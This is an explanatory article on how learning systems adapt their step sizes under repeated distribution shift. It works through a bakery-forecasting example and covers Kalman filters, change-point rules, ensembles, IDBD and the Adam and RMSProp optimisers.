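# How learning systems adjust their own learning rates under repeated distribution shift

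## What it means for a learner to set its own learning rate

A learning system that keeps receiving data needs a rule for how much each new observation should change what it has already learned. Usually a single number controls this, called the learning rate or step size in machine learning, the smoothing constant in forecasting and the gain in signal processing (George and Powell, 2006). In most systems an engineer picks the number before training starts, or writes a schedule that shrinks it over time. Both approaches work badly when the data keep changing, because the right value depends on how they change. Researchers have therefore built systems in which a second process adjusts the number during learning, and others that get a similar effect by different means.

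Suppose a program forecasts how many loaves a bakery will sell each day. The customers change their habits every few weeks and sometimes change back: a nearby office fills up and sales go from about 200 a day to about 260, then the staff return to working from home and sales drop to 200 again. The simplest forecaster keeps a single estimate and corrects it every evening:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (actual sales − old estimate)

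The part in brackets is the error. *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the same rule. On the first day after the office fills, the estimate is 200, sales are 260 and the error is 60. A step size of 0.1 moves the estimate by 6, to 206. A step size of 0.5 moves it to 230, and a step size of 1 sets tomorrow's forecast equal to today's sales. Forecasters mostly use step sizes between about 0.1 and 0.3, according to Portland State University's *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, because correcting the whole error would make the forecast follow random variation.

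Even within that range, the choice of step size matters. If sales stay at 260, a step size of 0.1 removes a tenth of the remaining gap each day, so the forecaster needs 22 days to close nine tenths of it. By then the customers may have changed again. At 0.3 it needs only 7 days, but its estimate is noisier. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) uses the same kind of running average to track a classifier's accuracy, and its formula for the average's effective sample size comes to (2 − step size) / step size. When demand is stable, the forecaster's estimate is therefore as steady at 0.1 as an average over 19 days of sales, and at 0.3 as steady as an average over fewer than 6.

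A neural network adjusts many numbers, called weights, instead of the single estimate. The standard training method moves each weight by the step size times the gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. All the weights can share one step size, or each can have its own.

### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a change in a learner's data, either in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Suppose the bakery's program also takes in the temperature and the day of the week. A heatwave that brings temperatures outside the range of its past data is a shift in the inputs, also called covariate shift or virtual drift. The relation shifts when the office fills, because a mild Tuesday has the same inputs as last month but the bakery now needs 60 more loaves. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) notes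 that a changed relation typically requires retraining or a reset, while a change in the inputs only sometimes accompanies a changed relation. If hot weather affects bread sales the way the model already predicts, the model needs no correction during a heatwave.

Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a shift's width as the distance between its start and its end. An abrupt shift has width zero. In a wider shift, either the old and new conditions alternate, with the new one appearing more and more often, or a single condition changes gradually from one state to another. The term "concept drift" is more useful when limited to gradual change in whatever the learner is trying to predict, though much of the literature uses it for every kind of change, including sudden ones.

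An estimate updated with a fixed step size never catches up with steady drift. Prati and de Faria's formula, rewritten in terms of the step size, gives the lag as the daily movement times (1 − step size) / step size. If demand climbs by 2 loaves a day, the estimate trails by 18 loaves with a step size of 0.1, and by about 5 with a step size of 0.3, for as long as the climb lasts.

A recurring shift is a return to conditions the learner has met before. In *Continuous Evolution Pool*, Zhan, Jin and colleagues (2025) define it using three moments in time, with the same condition at the first and third and a different one at the second. Their standard example is electricity use through the seasons; a survey, *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), gives the example of card fraud that spikes every Black Friday. The update rule above does not benefit from this repetition.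 As Prati and de Faria observe, a running average discounts past data by age, regardless of the condition it came from, so it treats a returning condition as new. *Retrieval-Augmented Memory for Online Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that train on a sliding window of recent data. When the office staff return for the third time, the bakery's forecaster, with a learning rate of 0.1, takes 22 days to adjust, as it did before.

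### Keeping old knowledge and taking in new

Raising the step size shortens those 22 days, but in a model with many weights it also speeds up the overwriting of things that are still true. In their position paper *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) describe this conflict, usually called the stability-plasticity dilemma. A system can fail by catastrophic forgetting, when new learning damages useful older abilities, or by loss of plasticity, when long training on changing data leaves a network less able to learn anything new. They argue that a bigger network does not resolve the dilemma, because something must still determine which estimates should persist and which should track current conditions.

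In *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning*, Degris, Javed and colleagues (2024) use a model with two weights to show why weights can need different step sizes. The correct value of one weight is always 0, and the correct value of the other flips at random between −1 and 1. The researchers tested many fixed pairs of step sizes and found the lowest error with 0 for the constant weight and about 0.33 for the flipping one, so any single step size shared by both is a compromise.

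A learner can sometimes do better by discarding what it learned from old data, as Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?*. They compare two learners that make the same number of updates. One trains on a mixture of all the data so far, and the other resets at each change and trains only on current data. In the bakery example, if nothing in the inputs reveals whether the office is full, the learner that pools everything might settle near 230, halfway between the two habits, and stay wrong by 30 loaves. The learner that resets starts far off but ends up right. If the time between changes is short, the pooled learner can still have the lower average error, because the other spends most of that time catching up. Beyond a certain length, which they call the critical task duration, the learner that resets does better on average.

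That threshold exists only when pooling leaves a lasting bias. The analysis also assumes that training converges within each condition and that the times of change are known, but nobody tells the bakery when conditions change. Still, the argument shows that full retention depends on the future resembling the whole of the past. When an old condition never returns, some forgetting is desirable.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

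A system that sets its own step size runs two loops. The inner loop learns the task, which in the bakery means correcting the sales estimate each evening. The slower outer loop adjusts the inner loop's step size, and could do so using the signs of the errors. After the office fills, a step size of 0.1 produces errors of 60, 54 and 48.6, all in the same direction, which suggests that the steps are too short. Errors that keep switching sign suggest that the steps are too long.

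In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a fairly literal case of a learner setting its own learning rate. A small network classified images while the experimenters swapped the labels of randomly chosen pairs of classes, so that images of zeros might suddenly count as nines. About every hundred images, an outer routine proposed a slightly higher or lower learning rate, depending on the class the network had just predicted. The routine then trained two simulated copies of the network on recent examples, one at the proposed rate and one at the current rate, and adopted the proposed rate if the first copy did better.

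With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-adjusting one. With a swap every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-adjusting network kept improving. It is unclear how much of this difference came from self-adjustment. All the networks started at a rate of 0.005, which may have been too low for these conditions, and the experimenters did not test Adam, a widely used optimiser that rescales each weight's updates. The outer loop was also flawed, because it raised the learning rate in unstable periods but hardly lowered it once conditions settled.

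### Four places where speed can be set

An outer loop can change more than step sizes. The most direct arrangement keeps the learning rule fixed and adjusts the optimiser's step sizes during operation, using either one step size for the whole model or one per weight. The weights change with every update.

An outer loop can also run before deployment. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes this procedure, called meta-learning. The outer loop draws a task from a family of related tasks, lets the inner loop train on a handful of examples, measures the remaining error, and adjusts the starting weights to reduce that error over many tasks. For the bakery, the tasks could be past changes in customers' habits at several hundred other shops, and the resulting starting weights would let the model adapt from a few days of sales. The outer loop can learn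 the update rule in the same way. In deployment, the outer loop has normally stopped, but the inner loop still changes the weights, using the better starting point or update rule.

Adaptation can also happen in a network's activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. A recurrent network that receives each day's sales can carry an internal state from one day to the next. After training on enough changes in buying habits, it can use that state to adapt to new ones with every weight fixed. Language models do something similar when examples in a prompt alter their answers. Some networks contain fast weights, a small memory that the network rewrites as it reads while its trained weights stay fixed. Whether such a network "changes its weights" therefore depends on which weights are meant.

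The remaining option is to store solutions and look them up. Zhan and colleagues keep a pool of forecasters and label each with the mean and spread of the data it handles. The system assigns a new stretch of data to the forecaster with the nearest label. If none is near enough, it copies the nearest one and trains the copy. It also drops forecasters that go unused for too long. Zhan and colleagues report errors up to 24% lower than those of the best competing methods on data with strong recurrence. The labels are crude, however, because two stretches of data with the same mean and spread but opposite weekly patterns would look identical. Looking up a forecaster doesn't change its weights, but this system continues to train the one it retrieves.

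*Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can change a model's behaviour while its weights stay frozen. The model classifies new rows of a table by reading a set of labelled example rows, and the method stores and restores those sets.

### Step size is not adaptation speed

Adaptation speed is how quickly performance recovers after a shift. For the bakery, it might be the number of days until the forecast is again within 10 loaves of the true number. Step size is one of many things that affect it. Degris and colleagues prefer "step size" to "learning rate" because the number does not measure how fast a system learns.

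A large step can overshoot. With a step size of 1.5, the bakery's estimate runs 200, 290, 245, 267.5, and closes in on 260 from alternating sides. At 2 it bounces between 200 and 320 indefinitely, and above 2 the errors grow. Nobody would choose such values for a plain average, but in a model with inputs, a much smaller step size can also overshoot. Suppose the prediction is one weight times one input. The rule moves the weight by step size × error × input, so the prediction for that same input moves by step size × error × input squared. If the input is 5, a step size of 0.1, which was cautious for a single estimate, produces a correction two and a half times the error, and a shortfall of 60 loaves becomes an excess of 90.

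A model can also recover quickly with a tiny step size, or without any weight updates. Wu and colleagues tested their frozen model on three standard artificial streams in which an old condition returns. Over the first five batches after the return, the model was right between 17% and 51% of the time when it read only the most recent rows, and at least 99% of the time when it was given stored rows from the earlier visit. The 99% is an upper bound because the experimenters picked the right rows by hand. Emptying the window of recent rows when a change was detected raised accuracy to between 81% and 88%, so much of the error on those streams came from stale examples, and removing them gave most of the improvement.

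How much recall adds beyond that depends on how hard the old condition is to relearn. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the easiest conditions took 50 rows and the hardest more than 1,000. Recall is also sensitive to where the changes fall. When they shifted the changes by 200 rows, so that stored segments of 500 rows mixed two conditions, recall went from about 3 percentage points better than the emptied window to nearly 4 points worse.

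The benefit seems to survive repeated use. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) tracked a system that reuses stored state through twelve revisions of what it had to recognise. On four successive returns to the original definition, its accuracy was between 90.5% and 90.9%, compared with 91.4% the first time.

Whoever runs the bakery's forecaster therefore has to work out how fast it should adapt, given how often customers change and how much sales vary from day to day. In simple cases, an exact formula gives the best step size for a given drift, and people and animals face a version of the same problem. The owner also needs to know which of the four mechanisms can find the right speed without being told when customers have changed. Once a mechanism is running, someone has to check that forecasts really recover sooner, and that the last few changes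 were not just easier ones. The mechanism can also fail in its own ways, for instance with a step size that climbs and never comes down, so the owner needs to know which quantities to log and how to recognize trouble in them. If the program passed its tests in March and has been adjusting itself ever since, the owner also has to ask how well the test results still apply in June.

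## Working out how fast a learner should adapt

The best step size for the bakery's forecaster depends on how fast demand changes and how much daily sales vary around it. With a simple model of both, we can calculate the best step size exactly.

### The best step size for steady drift

Suppose true demand follows a random walk, so that every night it moves up or down by a random amount that averages zero. The variance of these moves is the drift variance, σ². The forecaster sees only each day's sales, which equal true demand plus random observation noise. For now, this noise has a variance of 1.

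On any morning there is a gap between true demand and the estimate. When the day's sales come in, a step size of α closes a fraction α of that gap, but it also moves the estimate by α times the day's noise. Demand then moves again overnight, so

next gap = (1 − α) × gap − α × noise + overnight move

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Write P for the average squared gap. Once the forecaster has run long enough, P stays the same from day to day, which means that

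P = (1 − α)² P + α² + σ²

and therefore

P = (σ² + α²) / (α(2 − α))

A small α makes the denominator small, so the estimate lags behind the drift. A large α lets in more noise through the α² on top. Setting the derivative to zero leaves α² + σ²α − σ² = 0. If the noise variance is not 1, the same equation holds with σ² replaced by the ratio q = drift variance / noise variance, and its positive solution is

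best α = (−q + √(q² + 4q)) / 2

Degris and colleagues, who include Richard Sutton, credit this formula to a 1981 paper of his. The learning rate it gives depends only on the ratio of drift to scatter. When drift is slow, the rate is close to √q, the typical overnight move divided by the typical scatter.

Say the bakery's sales scatter around true demand with a standard deviation of 10 loaves. If demand moves by about 1 loaf a night, q is 0.01 and the best step size is 0.095. If it moves by about 10 loaves a night, q is 1 and the best step size is 0.618. The table gives the average squared gap P for these and two other step sizes, in units of the noise variance.

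| | α = 0.095 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.618 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift (q = 0.01) | 0.105 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 1.01 |
| Fast drift (q = 1) | 5.57 | 2.14 | 1.62 | 2.00 |

Swapping the two best step sizes roughly doubles the typical gap, from 3.2 loaves to 6.8 in the slow world and from 12.7 to 23.6 in the fast world. P grows without limit as the step size approaches zero, but raising the step size to 1 only brings P to the sum of the drift and noise variances. An owner who can't tell which world the bakery is in would do reasonably well with a step size of 0.3.

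Small mistakes matter much less. In the slow world, doubling or halving the best step size raises P by about a quarter. The owner would struggle to notice, because the errors in the sales record also contain the noise, so their average square would rise only from 1.105 to about 1.13.

The formula assumes that both variances are known and constant, and that a forecaster has a single estimate to correct. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from a more general method, the Kalman filter, which recalculates the step size after every observation:

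α = (uncertainty + drift variance) / (uncertainty + drift variance + noise variance)

Uncertainty here is the variance of the forecaster's belief about demand after the previous day's sales. A new forecaster starts with high uncertainty, so its step size α starts near 1. Each day's sales reduce the uncertainty until they remove only as much as the overnight drift adds, when α equals the value from the formula above.

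### Why large errors do not settle the matter

When the forecaster's errors grow, it should adapt faster if demand has started to drift more, but more slowly if sales have become noisier.

Two shops can have day-to-day changes in sales of the same typical size and still need very different step sizes. Each daily change combines one night's drift and two days' noise, so its variance is the drift variance plus twice the noise variance. This total is 300 in a shop where both variances are 100, and also in a shop where the drift variance is 2 and the noise variance is 149. The best step size is 0.62 in the first shop and 0.11 in the second.

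Degris and colleagues show that an optimiser that reacts only to the size of errors can change its step size in the wrong direction. They tracked a random walk observed with a noise variance of 1 and redrew the drift's standard deviation from between 0 and 3 every 50,000 steps, so the best step size ranged from 0 to about 0.91. RMSProp, a standard optimiser, divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. In this problem the gradient is just the error, so RMSProp took smaller steps when the drift sped up, although it needed larger ones. A method that follows the gradient of the error with respect to the step size tracked the best value. The test kept the noise constant, however, and smaller steps would have been the right response if the noise had grown instead of the drift.

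A learner can tell drift from noise by the correlation between one outcome and the next. Piray and Daw point out that drift raises this correlation, while noise lowers it. In the shop with little drift, an unusually good day is mostly luck and sales tend to fall back the day after, so successive daily changes in sales have a correlation of about −0.50. In the other shop, part of each rise lasts, and the correlation is −0.33. Over 100 days, chance typically shifts such a correlation by about 0.08, so the owner could only just tell the shops apart. Learning the right step size can therefore take much longer than adapting to any one change.

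Piray and Daw built a model that learns both variances while it tracks the target. An exact calculation is intractable, so the model keeps many guesses about the two variances, runs a Kalman filter for each, and gives more weight to the guesses that predict the observations well. They simulated all four combinations of low and high drift with low and high noise. The model estimated both quantities, and its learning rate was higher when drift was high and lower when noise was high. The simulated data came from the kind of random walk the model assumes, which favours the model.

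They also disabled the model's ability to detect one of the two variances, and it then attributed that variance's effects to the other. A learner that takes the noise level as fixed, for example, treats extra noise as extra drift, so it raises its learning rate when it should lower it.

### When conditions change all at once

When demand follows a random walk, it moves every night, so the best step size is the same whether the latest error was 5 loaves or 60. But the bakery's office fills up on one particular day, so in that case the step size should be high just after the change and low the rest of the time.

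Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, developed a rule for this case to explain how people revise their predictions. *Functional brain network reconfiguration during learning in a dynamic environment* gives it as

α = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Here Ω is the probability that conditions have changed since the last observation. The relative uncertainty, τ, is the share of the uncertainty about the next observation that comes from not knowing the current average, with noise making up the rest. The learner calculates Ω from its latest observation:

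Ω = U × H / (U × H + N × (1 − H))

H is the hazard rate, the chance of a change on any given day. U is how likely today's sales would be if a change had just occurred and every new level were equally plausible. N is how likely today's sales would be if nothing had changed.

Suppose the bakery's customers change their habits every 20 days on average, new levels of demand can lie anywhere from 0 to 300, and the noise again has a standard deviation of 10. Nine days have passed since the last change and the estimate is 200, so the relative uncertainty is 0.1. Sales of 215 give a step size of 0.11, barely more than if the forecaster suspected no change. Sales of 230 give 0.29, sales of 240 give 0.88, and sales of 260 give almost 1. With sales of 260, the forecaster closes the gap in a single day, which would take several weeks with a fixed step size of 0.1.

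Afterwards the estimate rests on a single day's sales, so it is uncertain. As long as nothing looks like another change, the next step sizes are about 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which makes the estimate the plain average of all sales since the change.

The step size depends heavily on the noise level and rate of change that the learner assumes. If the noise had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, the 40-loaf error would give a step size of 0.15 instead of 0.88. If customers changed only once in 200 days, it would give 0.43. A learner that doesn't know these values has to estimate them, which brings back the problem of separating change from noise.

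Two other situations cause trouble. If a wedding party buys 60 extra loaves, the forecaster jumps to 260 and is badly wrong the next day. It then jumps back to about 200, but it has discarded nine days of evidence and has to start averaging again. If demand climbs slowly, no single day looks like a change, so the step size keeps falling and the estimate trails further behind until an error is large enough to trigger a jump.

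### Dynamic regret and schedules under shift

Researchers usually measure the total extra loss from adapting too slowly or too much as dynamic regret. This is the learner's expected loss each day minus the expected loss of the best possible model for that day's conditions, summed over all days. The subtraction removes the loss due to noise, which even the best model can't predict. For the random-walk bakery, with squared error as the loss, the dynamic regret per day is P.

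An older measure compares the learner with the best fixed model in hindsight. If the bakery's two levels of demand are equally common, a learner that always predicts the midpoint has no regret by that measure, but its dynamic regret includes the 30-loaf error it makes every day.

*Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift* (Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues, 2023) works out step sizes that keep dynamic regret low. In one example, the correct weights of a two-weight model jump every 100 steps. Of four fixed step sizes between 0.003 and 0.1, the largest made the model's weights move most erratically but had the least regret, because the weights caught up fastest after each jump.

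Their most precise result concerns linear regression. The learner keeps a running estimate, v, of the squared distance between its weights and the correct ones, and uses

step size = B × v / ((d + 1) × v + d × noise variance)

up to a fixed maximum. B is the number of examples per update and d the number of weights. This resembles the Kalman filter's rule, since the step size is large when the learner's uncertainty is large compared with the noise. Each shift increases v and further training reduces it.

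When the correct weights jumped every 40 steps, the step size returned to its maximum at each jump and then fell, much as it does under the change-point rule. When the weights shifted smoothly, larger movements kept the step size higher. With no shift, the step size eventually fell in proportion to 1/time, as in a plain average.

The schedule is optimal for an upper bound on the regret, not for the regret itself. The derivation also assumes small steps, a fixed input distribution, and a known size for every shift. When the sizes are unknown, Fahrbach and colleagues suggest estimating them from how far the learner's weights have recently moved. That seems risky because, with a large step size, noisy data moves the weights a lot even when nothing has changed. This movement could be mistaken for drift, which would keep the step size high. With a tiny step size, the weights hardly move, so a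 real shift could be missed.

They extend the approach to other convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one, and in this setting they also allow the inputs to shift. The step size again rises with the size of the shift. For strongly convex losses, which curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, they prove a lower bound on the regret that matches the upper bound except for constants. These results require limits on gradient noise, curvature, and how far the correct weights can lie from the learner's.

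For neural networks, the guarantee is much weaker. Fahrbach and colleagues replace regret with the squared size of the gradient, so a network stuck in a poor local minimum scores well. The schedule they derive still raises the step size when the data shift.

Their neural-network experiment tests the general idea but not that schedule. A small network classified a simulated stream of mouse pancreas cells from the activity of ten genes, while the mix of cell types changed three times in 600 steps. They trained it with Adam at several initial learning rates. A rate of 0.01 gave less regret than 0.001, 0.003 or 0.03, and training diverged at 0.1. Resetting Adam at each change, which increases its step size, reduced the regret further. But they knew when the changes came and timed the resets to match.

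### Running several memory lengths at once

A learner can avoid estimating the drift if it keeps several versions of itself with different memory lengths and checks which one currently works best. A longer memory acts like a smaller step size. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in the Accuracy Weighted Ensemble (AWE) method, which works with any network and any online training procedure.

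The simplest version, which starts a new learner in every round and keeps them all, soon requires too much computation. AWE instead divides the timeline into intervals of different lengths (the whole period, halves, quarters and so on) and adds a second set, offset from the first. Each interval has its own learner, which starts from scratch when the interval begins and is removed when it ends. The number of active learners grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. For 1,024 rounds, it never exceeds about 20.

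Baby and colleagues prove that this small pool always contains a learner trained on a suitable span of recent data. For example, if conditions have stayed the same for 40 rounds, at least one active learner has trained on data from 10 or more of those rounds and on none from before them.

AWE then has to find that learner without knowing when the change happened. It sets aside part of each round's labelled data and scores every learner on it. Using scores from more rounds reduces noise but may include outdated conditions. So AWE compares a learner's accuracy over the last few rounds with its accuracy over twice as many. If the two agree to within sampling error, it doubles the window and checks again; if they differ, it stops. It then predicts with either the best single learner or a weighted combination of all of them, whichever has the higher estimated accuracy.

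The extra error from choosing among the learners shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of test data collected since the last change. The theorem doesn't cover how good the best learner is, which depends on the training procedure. The proof also assumes that labels arrive after every round and that the number of changes in conditions grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A bakery whose customers change every 20 days, forever, violates the second assumption. AWE can still recover after each change, but its average regret may not shrink towards zero, because every change brings a new period of catching up.

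Baby and colleagues tested AWE with five training procedures on three datasets whose contents change naturally over the years. Average accuracy rose in all fifteen combinations:

- between 0.55 and 3.24 percentage points on FMOW, a set of satellite images
- between 0.70 and 1.10 points on news headlines from HuffPost
- between 0.13 and 1.67 points on research papers from the arXiv preprint server

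An earlier method from 2015, which also runs many learners started at different times, lowered accuracy in every case on the satellite images and research papers, by as much as 6 points. Its theoretical guarantees had also looked strong, so AWE's consistent gains are some evidence in its favor, even though most are small. Some of AWE's improvement may have come from combining several networks, which often helps even when the data don't shift.

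AWE's accuracy sometimes dropped at abrupt changes, because the latest test data came from the old conditions, but it soon recovered. AWE also has no special way of handling recurring shifts. When the office staff come back, only the learners with long memories have already trained on their data, and those learners have also trained on everything in between.

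## Adjusting step sizes while learning

AWE may have to train about 20 networks to find which memory length currently works. A learner can instead keep one model and calculate at every update whether slightly larger recent steps would have reduced the latest error. This calculation gives a meta-gradient, the derivative of a later loss with respect to the step size. An outer loop then adjusts the step size in the direction that lowers the loss.

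### IDBD line by line

Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, applied this idea to linear models, which predict by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. His algorithm, IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), keeps three numbers for each input: the weight, the logarithm of its step size, and a trace of the weight's recent updates. After each observation it calculates the error, which is the target minus the prediction, and then runs four lines for every weight:

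1. new log step size = log step size + meta step size × error × input × trace
2. step size = exp(new log step size)
3. new weight = weight + step size × error × input
4. new trace = trace × (1 − step size × input²) + step size × error × input

Line 3 is the ordinary weight update, and line 1 adapts the step size. Error times input gives the direction in which the latest observation pushes the weight, and the trace gives the direction of recent pushes. If the two agree, the earlier steps were too short, so the step size rises. If they disagree, the earlier steps overshot or followed noise, so the step size falls. The meta step size determines how strongly the step size responds. Updating the logarithm of the step size keeps it positive and means that the same adjustment changes a step size of 0.001 or 0.1 by the same percentage.

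Line 4 comes from differentiating line 3. The trace estimates how much the weight would differ now if its log step size had been slightly higher all along. A higher value would have enlarged the latest correction, which gives the last term. But a weight that had already moved further would have produced a smaller error, so line 4 shrinks the old trace by multiplying it by 1 − step size × input². If this factor is negative, IDBD sets it to zero. The derivation leaves out the effect of one weight's step size on the errors that correct the other weights.

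We can apply this to the bakery by measuring sales as the difference from 230 loaves, in units of 30 loaves. Sales are then +1 on days when the office is full and −1 on days when it is empty. The only input is a constant 1, the weight and trace start at 0, the step size starts at 0.1 and the meta step size is 0.5. The office is full for three days and then empties, and there is no noise.

| Day | Target | Error | Change in log step size | Step size | New weight | New trace |
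|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | +1 | 0.900 | +0.045 | 0.105 | 0.194 | 0.184 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.806 | +0.074 | 0.113 | 0.285 | 0.254 |
| 4 | −1 | −1.285 | −0.163 | 0.096 | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| 5 | −1 | −1.162 | −0.062 | 0.090 | 0.057 | −0.008 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.057 | +0.004 | 0.090 | −0.038 | −0.102 |
| 7 | −1 | −0.962 | +0.049 | 0.095 | −0.129 | −0.184 |

The step size rises as long as the errors keep the same sign. On day 4 the error is the largest so far, but its sign is opposite to the trace's, so the step size drops. It drops again on day 5 because the trace still has its old sign. It starts to rise on day 6 but doesn't get back above 0.113 until day 9, the sixth day with the office empty.

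The change-point rule from the previous section raises its step size almost to 1 after a surprising error. IDBD instead adjusts its step size toward one that works well on average over many changes, without detecting the changes themselves. In published tests, it has had hundreds of thousands of observations to do this.

When the target drifts steadily, IDBD is pushed towards the right value by the errors alone. Take the random-walk bakery again, with noise of variance 1, a step size of α and an average squared gap of P. Tomorrow's error contains 1 − α of today's gap and −α of today's noise, so the product of two successive errors averages

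(1 − α) × P − α

This is zero exactly when α equals the best value given by the previous section's formula. If α is lower, successive errors tend to have the same sign, and IDBD raises it. If α is higher, they tend to alternate in sign, and IDBD lowers it. So the owner doesn't need to know either variance.

However, IDBD initially raises a step size that is too small much faster than it lowers one that is too large. When drift is fast and the step size suits slow drift (0.095), the product averages 4.95. When drift is slow and the step size suits fast drift (0.618), it averages −0.44. After allowing for the trace's longer memory, the log step size initially rises about eight times as fast in the first case as it falls in the second.

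Sutton also interprets IDBD as a running form of cross-validation, because it tests the weights produced by the current step sizes on each new observation before training on that observation.

### Normalising gradients is a different operation

RMSProp and Adam also give every weight its own step size, but without checking how it affects the loss. RMSProp keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and uses

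step size for a weight = base step size / √(running average + small constant)

Adam does much the same, and also replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent gradients, known as momentum. Degris and colleagues call this way of adjusting step sizes normalisation, and distinguish it from methods such as IDBD that optimise the step size. All three algorithms need about the same amount of memory and computation.

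IDBD relies on the sign of the gradient, which RMSProp removes by squaring. So RMSProp's step size is the same whether the errors are all +1 or alternate between +1 and −1.

In the two-weight problem from the first section, the best step sizes are 0 for the constant weight and about 0.33 for the flipping one. Degris and colleagues started RMSProp on this problem with three different settings. It moved both step sizes up or down together, and in two of the three runs the step sizes ended further from the best pair than they had started. IDBD consistently moved them towards the best pair.

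A larger version of the task has 20 inputs. Fifteen of the correct weights are always 0, and the other five are +1 or −1. Every 20 observations, one of those five changes sign. Over 200,000 observations, Adam and RMSProp did slightly worse than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one well-chosen step size, while IDBD did much better. IDBD matched a version of SGD in which the experimenters had fixed the 15 irrelevant weights at zero and tuned the step size for the rest.

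Normalisation can't help here because all 20 inputs have the same variance and share one error, so their gradients are all about the same size. Separate step sizes help because the weights' corrections to that error add up. With 20 inputs of variance 1, a shared step size of 0.05 cancels the whole error on an average example. Once the step sizes for the 15 irrelevant inputs have fallen to zero, the other five can rise to 0.2 before they cancel the whole error, so their weights recover faster after a flip.

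IDBD also tracked the best step size in the previous section's random-walk test, while RMSProp moved its step size in the wrong direction. Sutton invented IDBD and co-authored these tests, and the weight-flipping problem comes from his 1992 paper, so the test conditions favoured IDBD.

Adam may still suit some changing streams. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on how far Adam's weights can lag behind the best current weights. Once the effects of the starting point have faded, Adam's bound has four parts: drift in the target, out-of-date gradients in the momentum, gradient noise that the momentum has not averaged away, and random fluctuations in the normalisation.

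Momentum keeps a share β₁ of the old average at each step. The noise part is proportional to (1 − β₁) / (1 + β₁), so at the common value of 0.9 it is a nineteenth of what it would be without momentum, but the part due to old gradients grows with β₁². A high β₁ therefore suits noisy, fairly stable data, and a low one suits data that drifts quickly. A high value of the similar setting for squared gradients makes the normalisation steadier but slower to adjust.

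Raising the small constant in Adam's denominator makes its normalisation weaker and steadier, which would explain why other researchers have found that a larger constant stabilises Adam when tasks change. The larger constant also shrinks the steps, so adaptation may be slower.

Sahu and colleagues compared Adam with SGD on four simulated problems. SGD did better when drift was high and noise was low, and Adam did better when drift was low and noise was high. These simulations are the main evidence for the comparison, because a larger upper bound for Adam does not prove that its actual error is larger. In three of the four problems, Sahu and colleagues judged the learner by how small the gradient was. This is a weak test for the same reason as in Fahrbach and colleagues' guarantee for neural networks.

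### The meta step size

IDBD's main weakness is that its meta step size must still be picked by hand. Degris and colleagues repeated the 20-input test with weights that flipped between −0.1 and 0.1, then between −10 and 10. The best meta step size changed by five orders of magnitude, while the best step size for plain SGD stayed the same.

Line 1 of the algorithm explains most of this. If the targets are ten times as large, so are the error and the trace, which makes the log step size change a hundred times as much. Increasing the weights from 0.1 to 10 multiplies the change by 10,000, which accounts for four of the five orders of magnitude. The fifth may come from the spacing of the values the researchers tried.

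The bakery's owner could run into this just by changing units. Counting in single loaves instead of units of 30 would make the errors 30 times as large and the changes in the log step size 900 times as large. On day 2, the log step size would rise by 40.5 instead of 0.045, multiplying the step size by about 4 × 10¹⁷. A meta step size of 0.00056 would restore the original behaviour, but the owner would have to know to choose it.

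One remedy is to normalise the meta-gradient. Autostep, which Mahmood and colleagues published in 2012 as a tuning-free version of IDBD, was an early attempt at this. *MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) describes a more general scheme, in which one standard optimiser updates the weights and another updates the log step sizes. If the second is Adam, it divides the meta-gradient by its typical size, so the units cancel. With the default meta step size of 0.001, each update then changes the log step size by roughly 0.001. Sharifnassab and colleagues used this default in all their main experiments without tuning it.

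This also limits how quickly the step size can change. Doubling it takes about 700 updates. If the data shift every 100 updates, the step size can change by only about 10% between shifts. It can settle on a good average value, but it can't rise after each shift and fall again before the next. A larger meta step size would allow that but would also make the step size respond more to noise.

MetaOptimize also accounts for longer-term effects than some earlier methods do. A large step now can reduce the next loss but increase later ones, so the algorithm is designed to minimise a discounted sum of all future losses. Those losses are not available yet, so when each one arrives, the algorithm calculates how earlier choices of step size affected it, giving older choices less weight. The practical versions leave out some terms, including the second derivatives of the loss.

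Hypergradient descent is the special case that uses only the next loss. Its simplest form has one step size for the whole model, which it raises when the latest gradient points the same way as the previous one and lowers when they point in opposite directions. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) claims the first rigorous theory of when this method converges. The theory doesn't yet cover noisy gradients or nonconvex losses, both usual in deep learning.

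### One step size or many

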